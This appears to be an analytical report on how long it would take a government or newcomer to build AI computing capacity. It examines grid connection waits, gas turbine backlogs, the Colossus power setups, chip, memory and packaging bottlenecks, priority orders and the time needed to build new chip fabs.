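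A government could move its own project to the front of this queue, but it would still have to wait for equipment. Large transformers are among the slowest items. Most manufacturers need two to four years to deliver one, according to Lovely. Quartr's *Siemens Energy (ENR) Pre-close call summary* (2026), a secondhand account of a call by one of the main manufacturers, gives a longer figure of around five years.

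GE Vernova (2026) told investors in July that its electrification division, which sells transformers, switchgear and whole substations, had $41 billion of equipment orders in hand and expected revenue of $14.5 billion to $15 billion for the year. That is nearly three years of work at the current rate. This figure is only a rough check because it averages many products, but it fits Lovely's range. Smaller equipment arrives sooner. Data center equipment in general takes 33 weeks on average, 50% longer than before 2020, according to DCNN's *Global data centre build-out projected to require $3tn*.

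### The Texas pause

Texas has the fastest-growing data center market in the United States. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking a connection and paused approvals for new large ones until it was complete. ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, then delayed its Batch Zero review (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Later that month, ERCOT said it aimed to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). Even on that schedule, the pause would add about four months to every affected project.

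ERCOT sent a survey of more than 250 questions to 247 large projects (at least 75 megawatts each) and 214 medium ones. The questions covered power, water, finances and ownership. Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that the survey went beyond what ERCOT needed to decide on connections and might drive some developers away.

On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to halt permits for data center projects. The order has no fixed end date, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). It could also block developers who had given up on the grid and planned to generate power on site, because large gas turbines need air permits from the same agency. Abbott also wants legislation that encourages data centers to bring their own generation, so the state may later favor the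 kind of project that its permit halt is delaying.

### Gas turbines and who has reserved them

A gas turbine burns gas to spin a generator. Large ones, called heavy-duty turbines, can each produce hundreds of megawatts and usually run in power plants. These plants often have a second turbine that runs on steam made with the first one's exhaust heat, which saves fuel but adds a lot of construction. Aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines that produce tens of megawatts each. Mobile turbines are smaller and sit on trailers. A builder can rent them and start them as soon as it has connected the gas and cables.

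Three companies dominate the market for large turbines. In August, Jaffe (2026) collected figures from all three for *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars*.

| Manufacturer | Annual output | Orders in hand | When a new customer is served |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 20 GW from the third quarter of 2026; 24 GW planned for 2028 and 30 GW for 2030 | 116 GW, including reservations | Mostly 2031 |
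| Siemens Energy | 15–16 GW in 2026 | 69 GW | After about three years |
| Mitsubishi | Plans to double its 2024 capacity | 32 or 35 GW | – |

Of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts, 53 are firm orders and 63 are slot reservations, for which customers pay to hold a place on the production schedule. In October the company expected to have at least 130 gigawatts under contract by the end of the year, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026).

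GE Vernova's planned output explains why its next free slots are so far off. If it makes 20 gigawatts a year until the end of 2027, 24 in 2028, about 27 in 2029 and 30 in 2030, it will deliver about 111 gigawatts between mid-2026 and the end of 2030, slightly less than it had already promised by July. It also has to reach those rates. It shipped 3 gigawatts in the second quarter, or 12 a year, although it told investors in July that it had reached an annual rate of 20. A BNP Paribas analyst whom Jaffe cites thinks the expansion to 30 depends on firm orders.

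Siemens Energy's figures are less consistent. Its orders of 69 gigawatts equal about four and a half years of output at this year's rate, but it gives a wait of about three years. Medium-sized turbines may come sooner than the largest ones, as the company has added capacity for about 30 more medium-sized turbines since 2025 and plans another 15. Output will also rise, and some customers have chosen later delivery dates. In the spring, an executive said that the company had no free slots until its 2028 financial year and that slots for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly, according to S&P Global.

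A state that ordered a large turbine in late 2026 would wait about as long for it as for a grid connection, and would then have to build the power plant. Aeroderivative turbines are quicker to install, but demand for them also exceeds supply. GE Vernova took orders for 61 in the second quarter and shipped 16.

Siemens Energy's customers pay extra for faster delivery, and GE Vernova's prices for new equipment orders were more than 20% higher in the first half of 2026 than at the end of 2025. Data center builders can justify the higher prices because their servers, which cost far more than the power equipment, would sit idle without power. Christian Bruch, the head of Siemens Energy, has said that the rush of orders from US data centers led many other customers to put off their decisions.

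Some states may already have a place in the queue for turbines. GE Vernova has about 100 turbine customers in 26 countries, and about 80% of its contracted gigawatts are for traditional customers such as power companies. A government whose national utility expects a turbine in 2027 could give it to a data center, which would leave less electricity for everyone else. This access is part of a state's latent capacity, but a count of its chips would not include it.

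### Other ways around the queue

Gas engines work like very large truck engines. Each produces perhaps 10 or 20 megawatts, so a gigawatt campus would need dozens of them and a crew to maintain them. But a builder can start with the first few and add the rest as they arrive, and the site loses little power when one breaks down. Fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it, and come in still smaller modules. They emit less of the pollution that makes air permits hard to get. Both suit a small or medium site that has to open soon. For a very large site, the limit becomes how fast factories can make them, as it does for turbines.

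All these machines need gas. At 40% efficiency, a one-gigawatt plant burns about 200 million cubic feet a day. If the nearest pipeline can't carry that much, the builder has to wait for a pipeline instead of a power line.

Batteries store electricity but don't generate it, so a site needs another source to recharge them. A 100-megawatt site would need 400 megawatt-hours of storage to run on batteries through a four-hour evening peak. Alongside another source, batteries are useful for smoothing the sudden swings in demand that xAI's engineers met at Colossus 1 and for covering the few hours when the grid has no spare capacity.

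A utility builds its network for the hottest or coldest hours of the year and has spare capacity for most of the rest. If a data center agrees to disconnect or run on its own power during, say, the worst 100 hours, the utility may be able to connect it without building a new line first. Shutting down for those hours would take away about 1% of the site's computing time. Operators can save a training run's progress and pause it, but a service that answers users needs a second site to take over. CommercialSearch's *Data Center Expansions Push the Sector Into New Territory* reports that Matt Landek, who heads JLL's data center division, says flexible demand, phased demand and backup generation can often speed up a connection, though he gives no figure for the time saved. The site would still need its substation and transformers, so these measures save the most time where the delay comes from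 distant lines.

Taking over an industrial connection is potentially the fastest route, because the line and substation are already there. An existing substation gave Abilene's developers a head start. But an empty factory may come with very little power, as the one that became Colossus 1 did. A closed steelworks or aluminum smelter would be far better, and a government could also shut one that is still running.

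### How xAI powered the two Colossus sites

In July 2024 the grid supplied Colossus 1 with about 6% of the power its first 100,000 processors needed. xAI made up most of the difference with mobile gas turbines. It started them without air permits, and local officials held that temporary turbines did not need permits in their first year.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, disagreed. It counted 35 turbines at the site in aerial images from spring 2025. In June, on behalf of the civil rights organization NAACP, it gave xAI formal notice that it intended to sue under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. In July the Shelby County Health Department granted a permit for 15 turbines. Colossus 1 had been running for about ten months by then, so the dispute did not delay its opening, but it created a risk that a court or regulator would make xAI switch off turbines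 the cluster depended on.

For Colossus 2, xAI put the turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, and Epoch AI thinks it may have done this to get approval faster. The first chillers were in place before the turbines were fully connected, so power was probably the last major component to be ready, about seven months after xAI bought the warehouse. That is still much faster than a grid connection, which takes four years in a busy market.

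After that, cooling seems to have limited capacity at least as much as power did. Epoch AI estimates that by June 2026 the cooling and power equipment could each support roughly 900 megawatts of IT power. It projects that in February 2027 xAI will have enough power equipment for 1.5 gigawatts, but thinks xAI will need mobile coolers to use all of it.

Another builder would find this hard to repeat. Including cooling and losses, 900 megawatts of IT power needs roughly a gigawatt of generation, a third of the gas turbine capacity GE Vernova shipped worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. xAI also began looking for turbines in 2024, before much of the current backlog had built up.

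### Is power now scarcer than chips?

Many people in the industry think that power is now the main limit on how fast AI computing can grow. According to Lovely, the trade group iMasons writes in its 2026 report that the bottleneck is power delivery rather than construction. JLL likewise treats power as the main criterion for choosing sites. Turbine makers' order books support this view, since companies are paying to reserve equipment for 2031, which they wouldn't do if they expected to find power easily.

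Data center delays are weaker evidence of long waits for power than they look. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported a February 2026 warning from the research firm Sightline Climate that as many as half of the data center projects due that year could be late. Up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity announced for 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. The causes included local opposition as well as power and grid equipment, and some of these projects may never have had a customer or the money to start.

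There is also good evidence that chips are scarce. The continuing shortage of high-bandwidth memory suggests that chip designers still want more than their suppliers can make. If power were the only constraint, finished chips would pile up and their makers would cut production. Power and chips can both be scarce because the shortages affect different builders. A company with a large allocation of Nvidia chips may have no powered hall to put them in, while a state with a closed smelter and a gas pipeline may have power but no place in Nvidia's queue. For a newcomer, which is the case that matters for conversion time, chips are probably harder to get than power, unless it wants to build on a very large scale.

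Cluster size matters because turbine production is limited. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 100 to 180 megawatts, including cooling and losses. At a rate of 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova produces that much turbine capacity in two to three days. A determined buyer could get that much by paying a premium, renting mobile units or taking over someone else's order. A cluster ten times as large would need two to five weeks of GE Vernova's output, not counting spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance.

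Many builders could not do this at the same time. About 20% of the gigawatts GE Vernova has under contract are for data centers, or 4 gigawatts a year at its current rate. If Siemens Energy sold the same share to data centers, it would add about 3 gigawatts a year. Together, the two companies could supply about seven one-gigawatt campuses a year, while JLL's forecast of almost 100 gigawatts over five years implies about 20. Data centers could take a larger share by outbidding power companies, but the grid would then get fewer new plants, and everyone still waiting for a connection would wait longer.

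## How long chips take to arrive from existing factories

A buyer who ordered AI chips from existing factories today would wait at least six to ten months to have them running, even with no other customers ahead. Most buyers would wait longer, because a few large companies have already reserved much of the output for 2027.

### From blank wafer to working rack

By a common rule of thumb, an advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to process. For each of a chip's many layers, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern, add new material, and clean and measure the result. The wafer returns to the same kinds of machines many times and spends much of those weeks waiting for a free one. Technicians then test each die to avoid joining a faulty processor to expensive memory.

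Memory makers produce the high-bandwidth memory in separate factories. They process the wafers, thin them, run vertical wires through the dies, and stack eight or more dies. As a rule of thumb, this takes about half a year. If a memory maker and a processor fab start on the same day, the memory will probably be ready after the processors.

Packaging joins the two, and Epoch AI's estimate of six to ten weeks covers the time from packaging to shipment. Server makers then mount the chips on boards, build the racks and test them under load. A buyer in a hurry would ship the racks by air. The last step is installation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), Nvidia claims that its largest cloud customers brought systems with its new Vera Rubin chips into production in about a month, twice as fast as with the previous generation.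 It is unclear when that month starts, but its length is roughly comparable to the 19 days from first rack to first training that Nvidia reported for Colossus 1.

| Step | Weeks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafer | 14–20 | Rule of thumb |
| Test of the dies | 1–2 | Assumption |
| Packaging with memory, up to shipment | 6–10 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Server and rack assembly | 2–4 | Assumption |
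| Air freight and customs | 1–2 | Assumption |
| Installation | 3–4 | Nvidia's claims for Colossus 1 and Vera Rubin |
| Total, with memory in stock | 27–42 | Sum |
| Total, if memory starts on the same day | 38–46 | 26 weeks for memory, then the steps from packaging on |

Half of these steps rest on assumptions, but company accounts provide a rough check. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports inventory equal to 87 days of production costs. Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reports inventory of $32 billion, or about 120 days of costs at that quarter's revenue and profit margin. Together the two companies hold about 30 weeks of goods, which is within the first range. Both were building up stock for new products, which inflates this figure, although accounts also understate it by valuing half-finished goods below their final cost.

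### Who has reserved the output

TSMC's customers now start planning their orders at least two to three years ahead, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Cloud companies, which buy from chip designers and not from TSMC, have also begun asking TSMC directly for capacity.

Few states could reserve as much supply as Nvidia does. Tom's Hardware reports that the company's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion three months later and $390 billion at the end of October. Of the $390 billion, $203 billion is for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, which covers most of 2027. That is more than double the $87 billion that TrendForce, a market research firm, cited in August for the same fiscal year.

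Even so, Nvidia can't meet its customers' demand. In August it said that customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in the coming fiscal year, but that its supply would allow growth of about 70%. If all those forecasts became orders, the unfilled orders at the end of the year would equal about nine weeks of Nvidia's output. In November Nvidia raised its estimate of the growth its supply would allow to 75%. It expects supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

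Some of that demand may not be real. C.C. Wei, the head of TSMC, told analysts in July that he believed each customer's forecast but that "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC lowers the total. It also checks on its customers' data centers, including the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. TSMC would therefore probably take a request from a state more seriously if the state had a data hall under construction than if it had only a budget.

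Large customers also receive their chips gradually. Amazon's cloud division has agreed to deploy another 2 million Nvidia processors between August 2026 and July 2028, or about 83,000 a month if deliveries are even. The pace may depend as much on Amazon's data center space as on Nvidia's chip supply. Smaller customers usually buy through server companies such as Dell and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which compete with each other for chips and have lengthened their delivery times for AI servers, according to Manufacturing Dive.

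A new buyer can get chips either by waiting for suppliers to expand or by taking the place of customers who ordered earlier. The servers and networking for a cluster of 100,000 H100e cost about $2 billion to $3.5 billion. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data center products in the quarter to October, so the cluster would take up two or three days of its sales. Nvidia could supply that much by delaying other customers slightly. For a million H100e, it would need to divert most of a month's sales.

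### Memory, wafers and packaging in 2026

Suppliers and customers disagree about which part is scarcest. SiliconANGLE reports that in August Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, declined to rank the bottlenecks and said, "Our entire supply chain is challenged."

Packaging was the best-known bottleneck in 2023, when TSMC had about a fifth of its 2025 packaging capacity. Demand has since caught up with the expansion. In July 2026 Wei said that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging method from Intel because it would allow customers to use more of TSMC's wafers. Machines for testing chips were also in short supply. In October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that TSMC had promised to work with customers to ensure sufficient CoWoS capacity. This sounds less alarmed,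 but a company would be unlikely to promise its investors anything else.

Packaging is also the easiest of the three to expand. TSMC spends 70% to 80% of its capital budget on advanced wafer production and 10% to 20% on packaging, testing, masks and other items combined. Outside firms can take on some of the work. Nvidia has agreed to a deal worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor, and to invest billions more at Amkor's competitor SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus, which makes the small circuit boards under the chips, plans to raise the capacity it sets aside for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its present level.

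Advanced wafers became a more serious problem in the first half of 2026. On TSMC's April earnings call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), a JPMorgan analyst said that TSMC's customers were calling wafers their biggest constraint. TSMC usually stops adding capacity for a generation of chips once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for 3-nanometer chips and planned three more fabs, the first of which will start volume production in 2027. In July, another analyst asked whether demand for the newest wafers was 30% to 50% above supply, or more. Wei called the gap "very big" but gave no number.

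Memory prices have risen most visibly. Nvidia told investors in August that they had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027, and it lowered its profit forecast as a result. Wei joked that he envied a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with 68% at TSMC. The gap in margins overstates the difference in scarcity, because TSMC deliberately holds its prices down. Wei said that customers couldn't survive a fourfold or fivefold price increase. A wafer shortage therefore mostly lengthens waits, while a memory shortage also raises prices sharply.

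Nvidia's contracts are better evidence that the memory shortage will last. The company has long-standing relationships with all three memory makers, yet it attributed the latest jump in its commitments mainly to multiyear memory purchases. It would be unlikely to commit so much money if it expected memory to become plentiful soon. TrendForce expects the shortage to last through 2028, a year longer than Epoch AI estimates.

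For a new buyer, memory is probably the hardest of the three to get now, followed closely by advanced wafers. The buyer can try to outbid phone makers for wafers, but it has to take memory from another AI chip designer or pay a memory maker to switch production from ordinary memory.

### More chips without a new fab

A new fab takes years to build, so TSMC is also trying to get more from its existing ones, partly by converting equipment. Chips of the 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer generations use many of the same kinds of machines, and TSMC is refitting 5-nanometer tools in Tainan, Taiwan, for 3-nanometer work. The converted tools produce fewer wafers, because a 3-nanometer wafer generally needs more passes through the EUV machines. The conversion also reduces capacity for the older generation, including Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which TSMC makes with a variant of its 5-nanometer process.

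Fabs of different generations can also share work. When a 3-nanometer fab runs short of one type of machine, a 7-nanometer or 5-nanometer fab with spare time on a similar machine can take over some of the steps. TSMC also raises the productivity of all its fabs, for instance by getting more wafers through each machine. It is closing two old fabs, which process smaller wafers, to free up their floor space.

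TSMC's sales give an idea of how much this has helped. The 3-nanometer generation's share of wafer revenue rose from 25% in the first quarter of 2026 to 33% in the third, while the 5-nanometer generation's share fell from 36% to 28%. The third-quarter shares come from Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Total revenue grew from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period. If the shares are applied to total revenue, 3-nanometer sales rose from about $9 billion to $15 billion a quarter, while 5-nanometer sales stayed at about $13 billion despite its smaller share.

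That is an increase of about 70% in half a year, before any of the three additional 3-nanometer fabs had opened. Higher prices and the normal growth of existing fabs must account for some of it. Wafer shipments across all process generations rose more slowly. Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026) reports shipments of 4.476 million wafers in the third quarter, about 10% more than in the second, and says TSMC still can't keep up with demand.

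Phone makers don't seem to have lost many wafers to AI so far. Their share of TSMC's revenue fell from 26% to 21% between the first and third quarters, but the revenue from them rose slightly, from about $9.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Sales of high-performance computing chips, which include AI processors, rose by about $10 billion. Wafers may still shift from phones to AI, because memory has become so expensive that it is hurting sales of cheaper phones and computers, which would leave TSMC with wafers to sell to others. *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* (周, 2026) also reports that TSMC expects to double its yearly 2-nanometer capacity in 2027. As the makers of expensive phones move to that generation, they will free up 3-nanometer capacity.

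### What 10,000 wafers a month would yield

Suppose that TSMC moves 10,000 wafers a month from phones to AI processors. At an assumed price of $20,000 each, these wafers bring in $600 million a quarter, about 6% of its phone revenue. The computing power they would yield can be estimated from a few assumptions, with Nvidia's GB200 processor as the product:

- A wafer has room for about 62 dies of the largest printable size, and 80% of them work, which leaves 50.
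- Each processor uses two dies, so a wafer yields 25 processors.
- Packaging ruins 2% of them. 周 reports a success rate above 98% for a large version of TSMC's packaging.
- Each processor counts as 2.5 H100e, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's figures for Abilene.

One wafer then yields about 61 H100e, and 120,000 wafers a year yield about 7.4 million, enough for seven campuses the size of Abilene. The total would be 5.5 million if only 60% of the dies worked and 8.3 million if 90% did. A wafer of Rubin, Nvidia's newer processor, should yield more H100e because Rubin is faster.

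The same 3 million processors also need packaging and memory. With about 15 processors to each packaging wafer and eight stacks of memory to each processor, they would take 200,000 packaging wafers and 24 million stacks a year. The scarcest input sets the output:

H100e per year = 2.45 × min(25 × processor wafers, 15 × packaging wafers, memory stacks ÷ 8)

The factor 2.45 is the 2.5 H100e per processor after packaging losses.

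The packaging alone comes to about 16,700 wafers a month, roughly a quarter of what TSMC could package at the end of 2025. If the largest chip designers had left a tenth of TSMC's packaging capacity unclaimed, or about 7,000 wafers a month, and a newcomer had obtained all of it, the newcomer would have received 3.1 million H100e a year. More than half of the wafers taken from phone makers would have waited for packaging.

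Memory could limit output even further. Phones use a different kind of memory, so taking wafers from phone makers frees no high-bandwidth memory. If the buyer found only 6 million of the 24 million stacks, it could finish only 750,000 processors, or 1.8 million H100e, however many wafers and packaging slots it had.

Some chips, such as Nvidia's Groq processors, avoid the problem because they keep their data in memory on the processor itself and need no stacks. But Huang told investors that they produce much less total output at a higher cost, and he expects most data centers to use Rubin. Groq processors might help a state that wants very fast answers for some users, but they are a poor substitute for a training cluster.

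A single large cluster needs far less. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would take about 1,600 TSMC wafers, less than 0.04% of the company's quarterly shipments, and about 330,000 stacks of memory. TSMC could supply the wafers with little effect on its other customers. Getting the memory would still require a memory maker to cut other production or another customer to give up some of its supply.

### Priority orders and purchases

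A government can sometimes make a supplier serve it first. In the United States, the Defense Production Act allows the government to place "rated" orders for national defense. A company must generally accept a rated order and fill it before ordinary ones if that is the only way to deliver it on time. The company must also pass the priority on to its own American suppliers, so one order can get priority at several steps of the supply chain.

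A priority order changes who gets the chips but adds no capacity, and it can shorten manufacturing only a little. Fabs can rush a batch by sending it to the front of the line at every machine, which delays other batches, but each step still takes the same time. A government can save much more time by taking over goods that are nearly finished. Based on the table above, completed racks would be running in 4 to 6 weeks. Finished processors not yet in servers would take 6 to 10 weeks, and tested dies waiting for packaging would take 12 to 20, provided that memory was available.

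No government has jurisdiction over every step of production. Most of TSMC's fabs are in Taiwan, and SK Hynix and Samsung are based in South Korea. The United States has authority over Nvidia, Micron and TSMC's Arizona subsidiary, whose first fab has been in volume production since late 2024. But in January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits to start building its first packaging plant in Arizona, so an order for American wafers would not by itself produce finished AI chips. The US government would have to persuade allies to carry out the missing steps, though its authority over Nvidia would let it claim chips that foreign factories had already made for the company.

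The United States can also deny chips to others through export controls. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November that new controls would do the company little harm because demand far exceeded supply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. The Business Times' *Nvidia boosts forecast while quashing idea of Huang's return* reports that Nvidia also said on the call that it would stop shipping the older Hopper chips it had been licensed to sell to China. In a shortage, a seller loses almost no revenue by refusing a customer, since someone else will buy the chips. A country that the US government wants to keep out therefore can't count on Nvidia's commercial interest to protect its supply.

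A government without authority over a supplier can only get chips by buying them, and a high bid may not be enough. TSMC says it doesn't favor some customers over others, and in 2026 Nvidia absorbed higher costs to honor prices it had already agreed to. A new buyer would do better to offer something the supplier lacks, such as advance payment for new memory or packaging lines, much as Nvidia is doing. The buyer would get those chips only after the lines were running.

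A state could get chips faster by buying out another customer. A cloud company with racks due next month could sell its delivery, or rent the racks to the state once they were running. The buyer would have to pay for the company's lost business as well as the hardware, and the sale would still need any export license that US law requires. States on good terms with Washington already buy chips through ordinary sales. Nvidia says its sales for national AI projects, mostly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July 2026.

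## How long new chip factories take to build and ramp up

C.C. Wei told analysts on TSMC's April 2026 call that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach its planned output. Recent projects suggest that this is about right for an experienced company building in a location of its choice, but most other builders have needed longer.

### From empty land to first wafers

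A chipmaker first needs a site. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists the requirements. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day and as much electricity as 50,000 homes. It needs skilled workers, suppliers and an international airport nearby, but highways and railways must be far enough away that their vibrations don't disturb the machines.

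Permits for a large fab in the United States can take 12 to 18 months, according to a 2017 report by presidential advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*. The advisers considered air permits the main obstacle. Federal funding can add to the wait because it makes a project subject to federal environmental review. Full reviews took 4.5 years on average between 2013 and 2018. In 2024 Congress exempted many fabs subsidized under the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. The memory maker Micron still went through a full review for its complex near Syracuse, New York. It announced the project in October 2022 and broke ground in January 2026.

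Construction then starts with the shell and the cleanroom, where filters keep the air almost free of dust. Herbert Blaschitz of the construction company Exyte said at an industry symposium covered by Semiconductor Digest that a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. If each worker puts in 2,000 hours a year, finishing in 20 months takes an average of 9,000 to 12,000 workers, while finishing in 30 months takes 6,000 to 8,000.

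Crews then install about 2,000 machines, which the industry calls tools. Each one needs about 50 connections for power, water, gases and chemicals, or about 100,000 in all. By Exyte's figures, the building accounts for $4 billion to $6 billion of a total cost of more than $20 billion. Most of the rest goes to tools.

Before a new fab can sell chips, engineers have to qualify it. They check each tool separately, then run test wafers through the whole process until the chips meet their specifications. An advanced wafer takes three to five months to process. Engineers can run many trials at once, but they can't use the results of one to adjust the next until the wafers are finished. Customers usually test chips from the new fab too.

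A chipmaker can save time by training operators at another fab and ordering tools before the shell is up. Tools also arrive in batches, so one part of the cleanroom can start production while crews are still fitting out another. But some steps have to happen in order, and these form the fab's critical path. Crews can't install tools until the cleanroom is clean and has power, and engineers can't finish a test wafer until at least one tool of every necessary type is working.

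### CSET's 682 days and Exyte's 38 months

VerWey's study has the broadest data on construction times, covering about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. He used World Fab Forecast, an industry database, to count the days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 682 days, or a little over 22 months. Japan was fastest at 584 days, followed by South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654, Europe and the Middle East at 690, China at 701, the Americas (where most of the fabs are in the United States) at 736, and Southeast Asia at 781.

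Building a fab in the United States took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 days in the 2010s, while the number of new US fabs fell from 55 to 22. Taiwan built 27 fabs in each of those decades, and its average rose only from 610 to 642 days.

VerWey's data are weak evidence for his claim that US permit rules are partly to blame for the slowdown. He starts counting when construction starts, so a permit that delays groundbreaking by a year has no effect on his figures. Lack of practice explains the slowdown at least as well. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that few American builders have experience with fabs, and that builders compete with other industries for electricians and other workers. It also found that mechanical and electrical systems often arrived late, even when companies had ordered them well in advance.

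The averages for the 2010s are probably too low because they include only fabs that were in production by December 2020, which leaves out cancelled projects and slow ones started a few years before then. Larger fabs don't seem to take much longer to build. In the five Asian countries and regions that built fabs for at least 100,000 wafers a month, the average time for these fabs ranged from 655 to 731 days, close to the figure for fabs of all sizes.

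Exyte's figures are higher for the United States. Blaschitz said a fab takes 38 months there and 34 in Europe. For Taiwan, he cited one very large, American-owned fab that took about 20 months. He also said building in the West takes twice as long as in Taiwan, which implies 19 months for Taiwan based on the US figure. Exyte sells design and construction services, including digital models that it says help avoid delays, so it benefits when customers worry about long schedules.

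Much of the difference between the two sources comes from their different starting points. VerWey's figure for the United States is 918 days, or about 30 months, and covers only construction. Exyte's 38 months also include permits and design, which would account for the other eight months. Permits alone can take 12 to 18 months, but they can add less than that to the total because companies can design the fab and prepare the ground while they wait.

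The Taiwanese figures are harder to reconcile. VerWey's average for the 2010s is 21 months, so Exyte's figure should be longer if it also includes permits and design. But Exyte's example is a single project, which may have been unusually fast, and Blaschitz may have counted only its construction. Taiwan's science parks also offer companies land already prepared for industry, which leaves less to do before groundbreaking. In VerWey's data, construction alone took about 1.4 times as long in the United States as in Taiwan in the 2010s. Exyte's factor of two is plausible if it includes the months before construction.

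Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. He said construction drawings there leave out half the details in Western ones because the crews build fabs every day and don't need them. Training a workforce like that would take a government years, far longer than the week in which it can waive a permit.

### Recent projects

The table gives dates for fabs that companies have started or announced since 2018. Most of the dates come from the companies. The plans of Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and SK Hynix are as they stood in 2025 and may have changed since. "Months" means the time from groundbreaking to volume production.

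| Fab | Announced | Groundbreaking | First tools | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Fab 18, first phase, Tainan | – | Jan. 2018 | Early 2019 | Q2 2020 | 27–29 |
| TSMC, new 3-nanometer fab, Tainan | Apr. 2026 | – | – | First half of 2027 (plan) | – |
| TSMC, further 3-nanometer fab, Tainan | Oct. 2026 | – | – | First half of 2028 (plan) | – |
| TSMC Arizona 1 | May 2020 | Apr. 2021 | Dec. 2022 | Q4 2024 | 42–44 |
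| TSMC Arizona 2 | Dec. 2022 | By Dec. 2022 | 2026 | Q3 2027 (plan) | 55 or more |
| TSMC Arizona 3 | Apr. 2024 | Apr. 2025 | – | 2028 at the earliest (estimate) | 33 or more |
| TSMC Kumamoto 1, Japan | Nov. 2021 | Apr. 2022 | Late 2023 | Dec. 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC Kumamoto 2, Japan | Feb. 2024 | Oct. 2025 | – | 2028 (plan) | 27–38 |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Nov. 2021 | First half of 2022 | 2026 (plan) | 2026 (plan) | 43 or more |
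| Intel Ohio 1 | Jan. 2022 | Sept. 2022 | – | 2030 or 2031 (plan) | 88 or more |
| Rapidus, Chitose, Japan | Feb. 2023 | Sept. 2023 | Dec. 2024 | 2027 (plan) | 40–51 |
| SK Hynix M15X (memory), South Korea | Apr. 2024 | Apr. 2024 | Oct. 2025 | 2026 (plan) | 21–32 |

Companies publish a fab's opening date more readily than the date they expect it to reach full output. TSMC planned for 20,000 wafers a month at its first Arizona fab and 55,000 at its first Kumamoto fab, but gave no deadline for reaching those capacities.

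TSMC lost time at Arizona 1 mainly while installing tools, which took about two years, compared with little more than one at Fab 18 in Tainan. In July 2023 the company said it couldn't find enough workers skilled in installing such specialized equipment, and it postponed production from 2024 to 2025. It then sent technicians from Taiwan. Production began in the last quarter of 2024 after all, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) confirms.

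The delay at Arizona 2 had more to do with demand. TSMC first planned to start production in 2026, then postponed it to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had urged it to hurry. The building was complete by then but had no tools, according to Wei's remarks on SemiWiki (2026). Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that in October TSMC was installing the tools and had settled on the third quarter of 2027. If TSMC had wanted the fab urgently in 2023, it could probably have opened it much sooner.

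Japan's government paid for a large part of Kumamoto 1, and construction crews worked around the clock. The fab also makes older types of chips with processes that TSMC had used for years, so its engineers had less to work out. Even so, it took 32 months, well above the Japanese average of 19 in VerWey's data. TSMC delayed the start of work on Kumamoto 2, where it has since decided to make 3-nanometer chips. Wei blamed the delay on traffic around the first fab.

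Samsung and Intel delayed new fabs partly because they had trouble finding customers. Samsung originally wanted to open its Taylor fab in late 2024. The building was nearly finished long before the company ordered most of the tools, because it had few customers for the chips. In July 2025 Tesla signed a contract worth $16.5 billion, which gave Samsung a reason to equip the fab. Intel postponed its groundbreaking ceremony in Ohio in 2022 to press Congress to pass the CHIPS Act. After heavy losses, it slowed construction to match its finances and the demand for its chips, and moved the planned opening from 2025 to 2030 or 2031.

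Rapidus, which the Japanese government created with several large firms, has little experience but strong state support. It installed its first EUV machine 15 months after groundbreaking and had working test transistors by July 2025. It plans to begin mass production about two years after that, using a process it developed with IBM. A rich state with no chip industry would be in a similar position, except that it might not have a partner like IBM.

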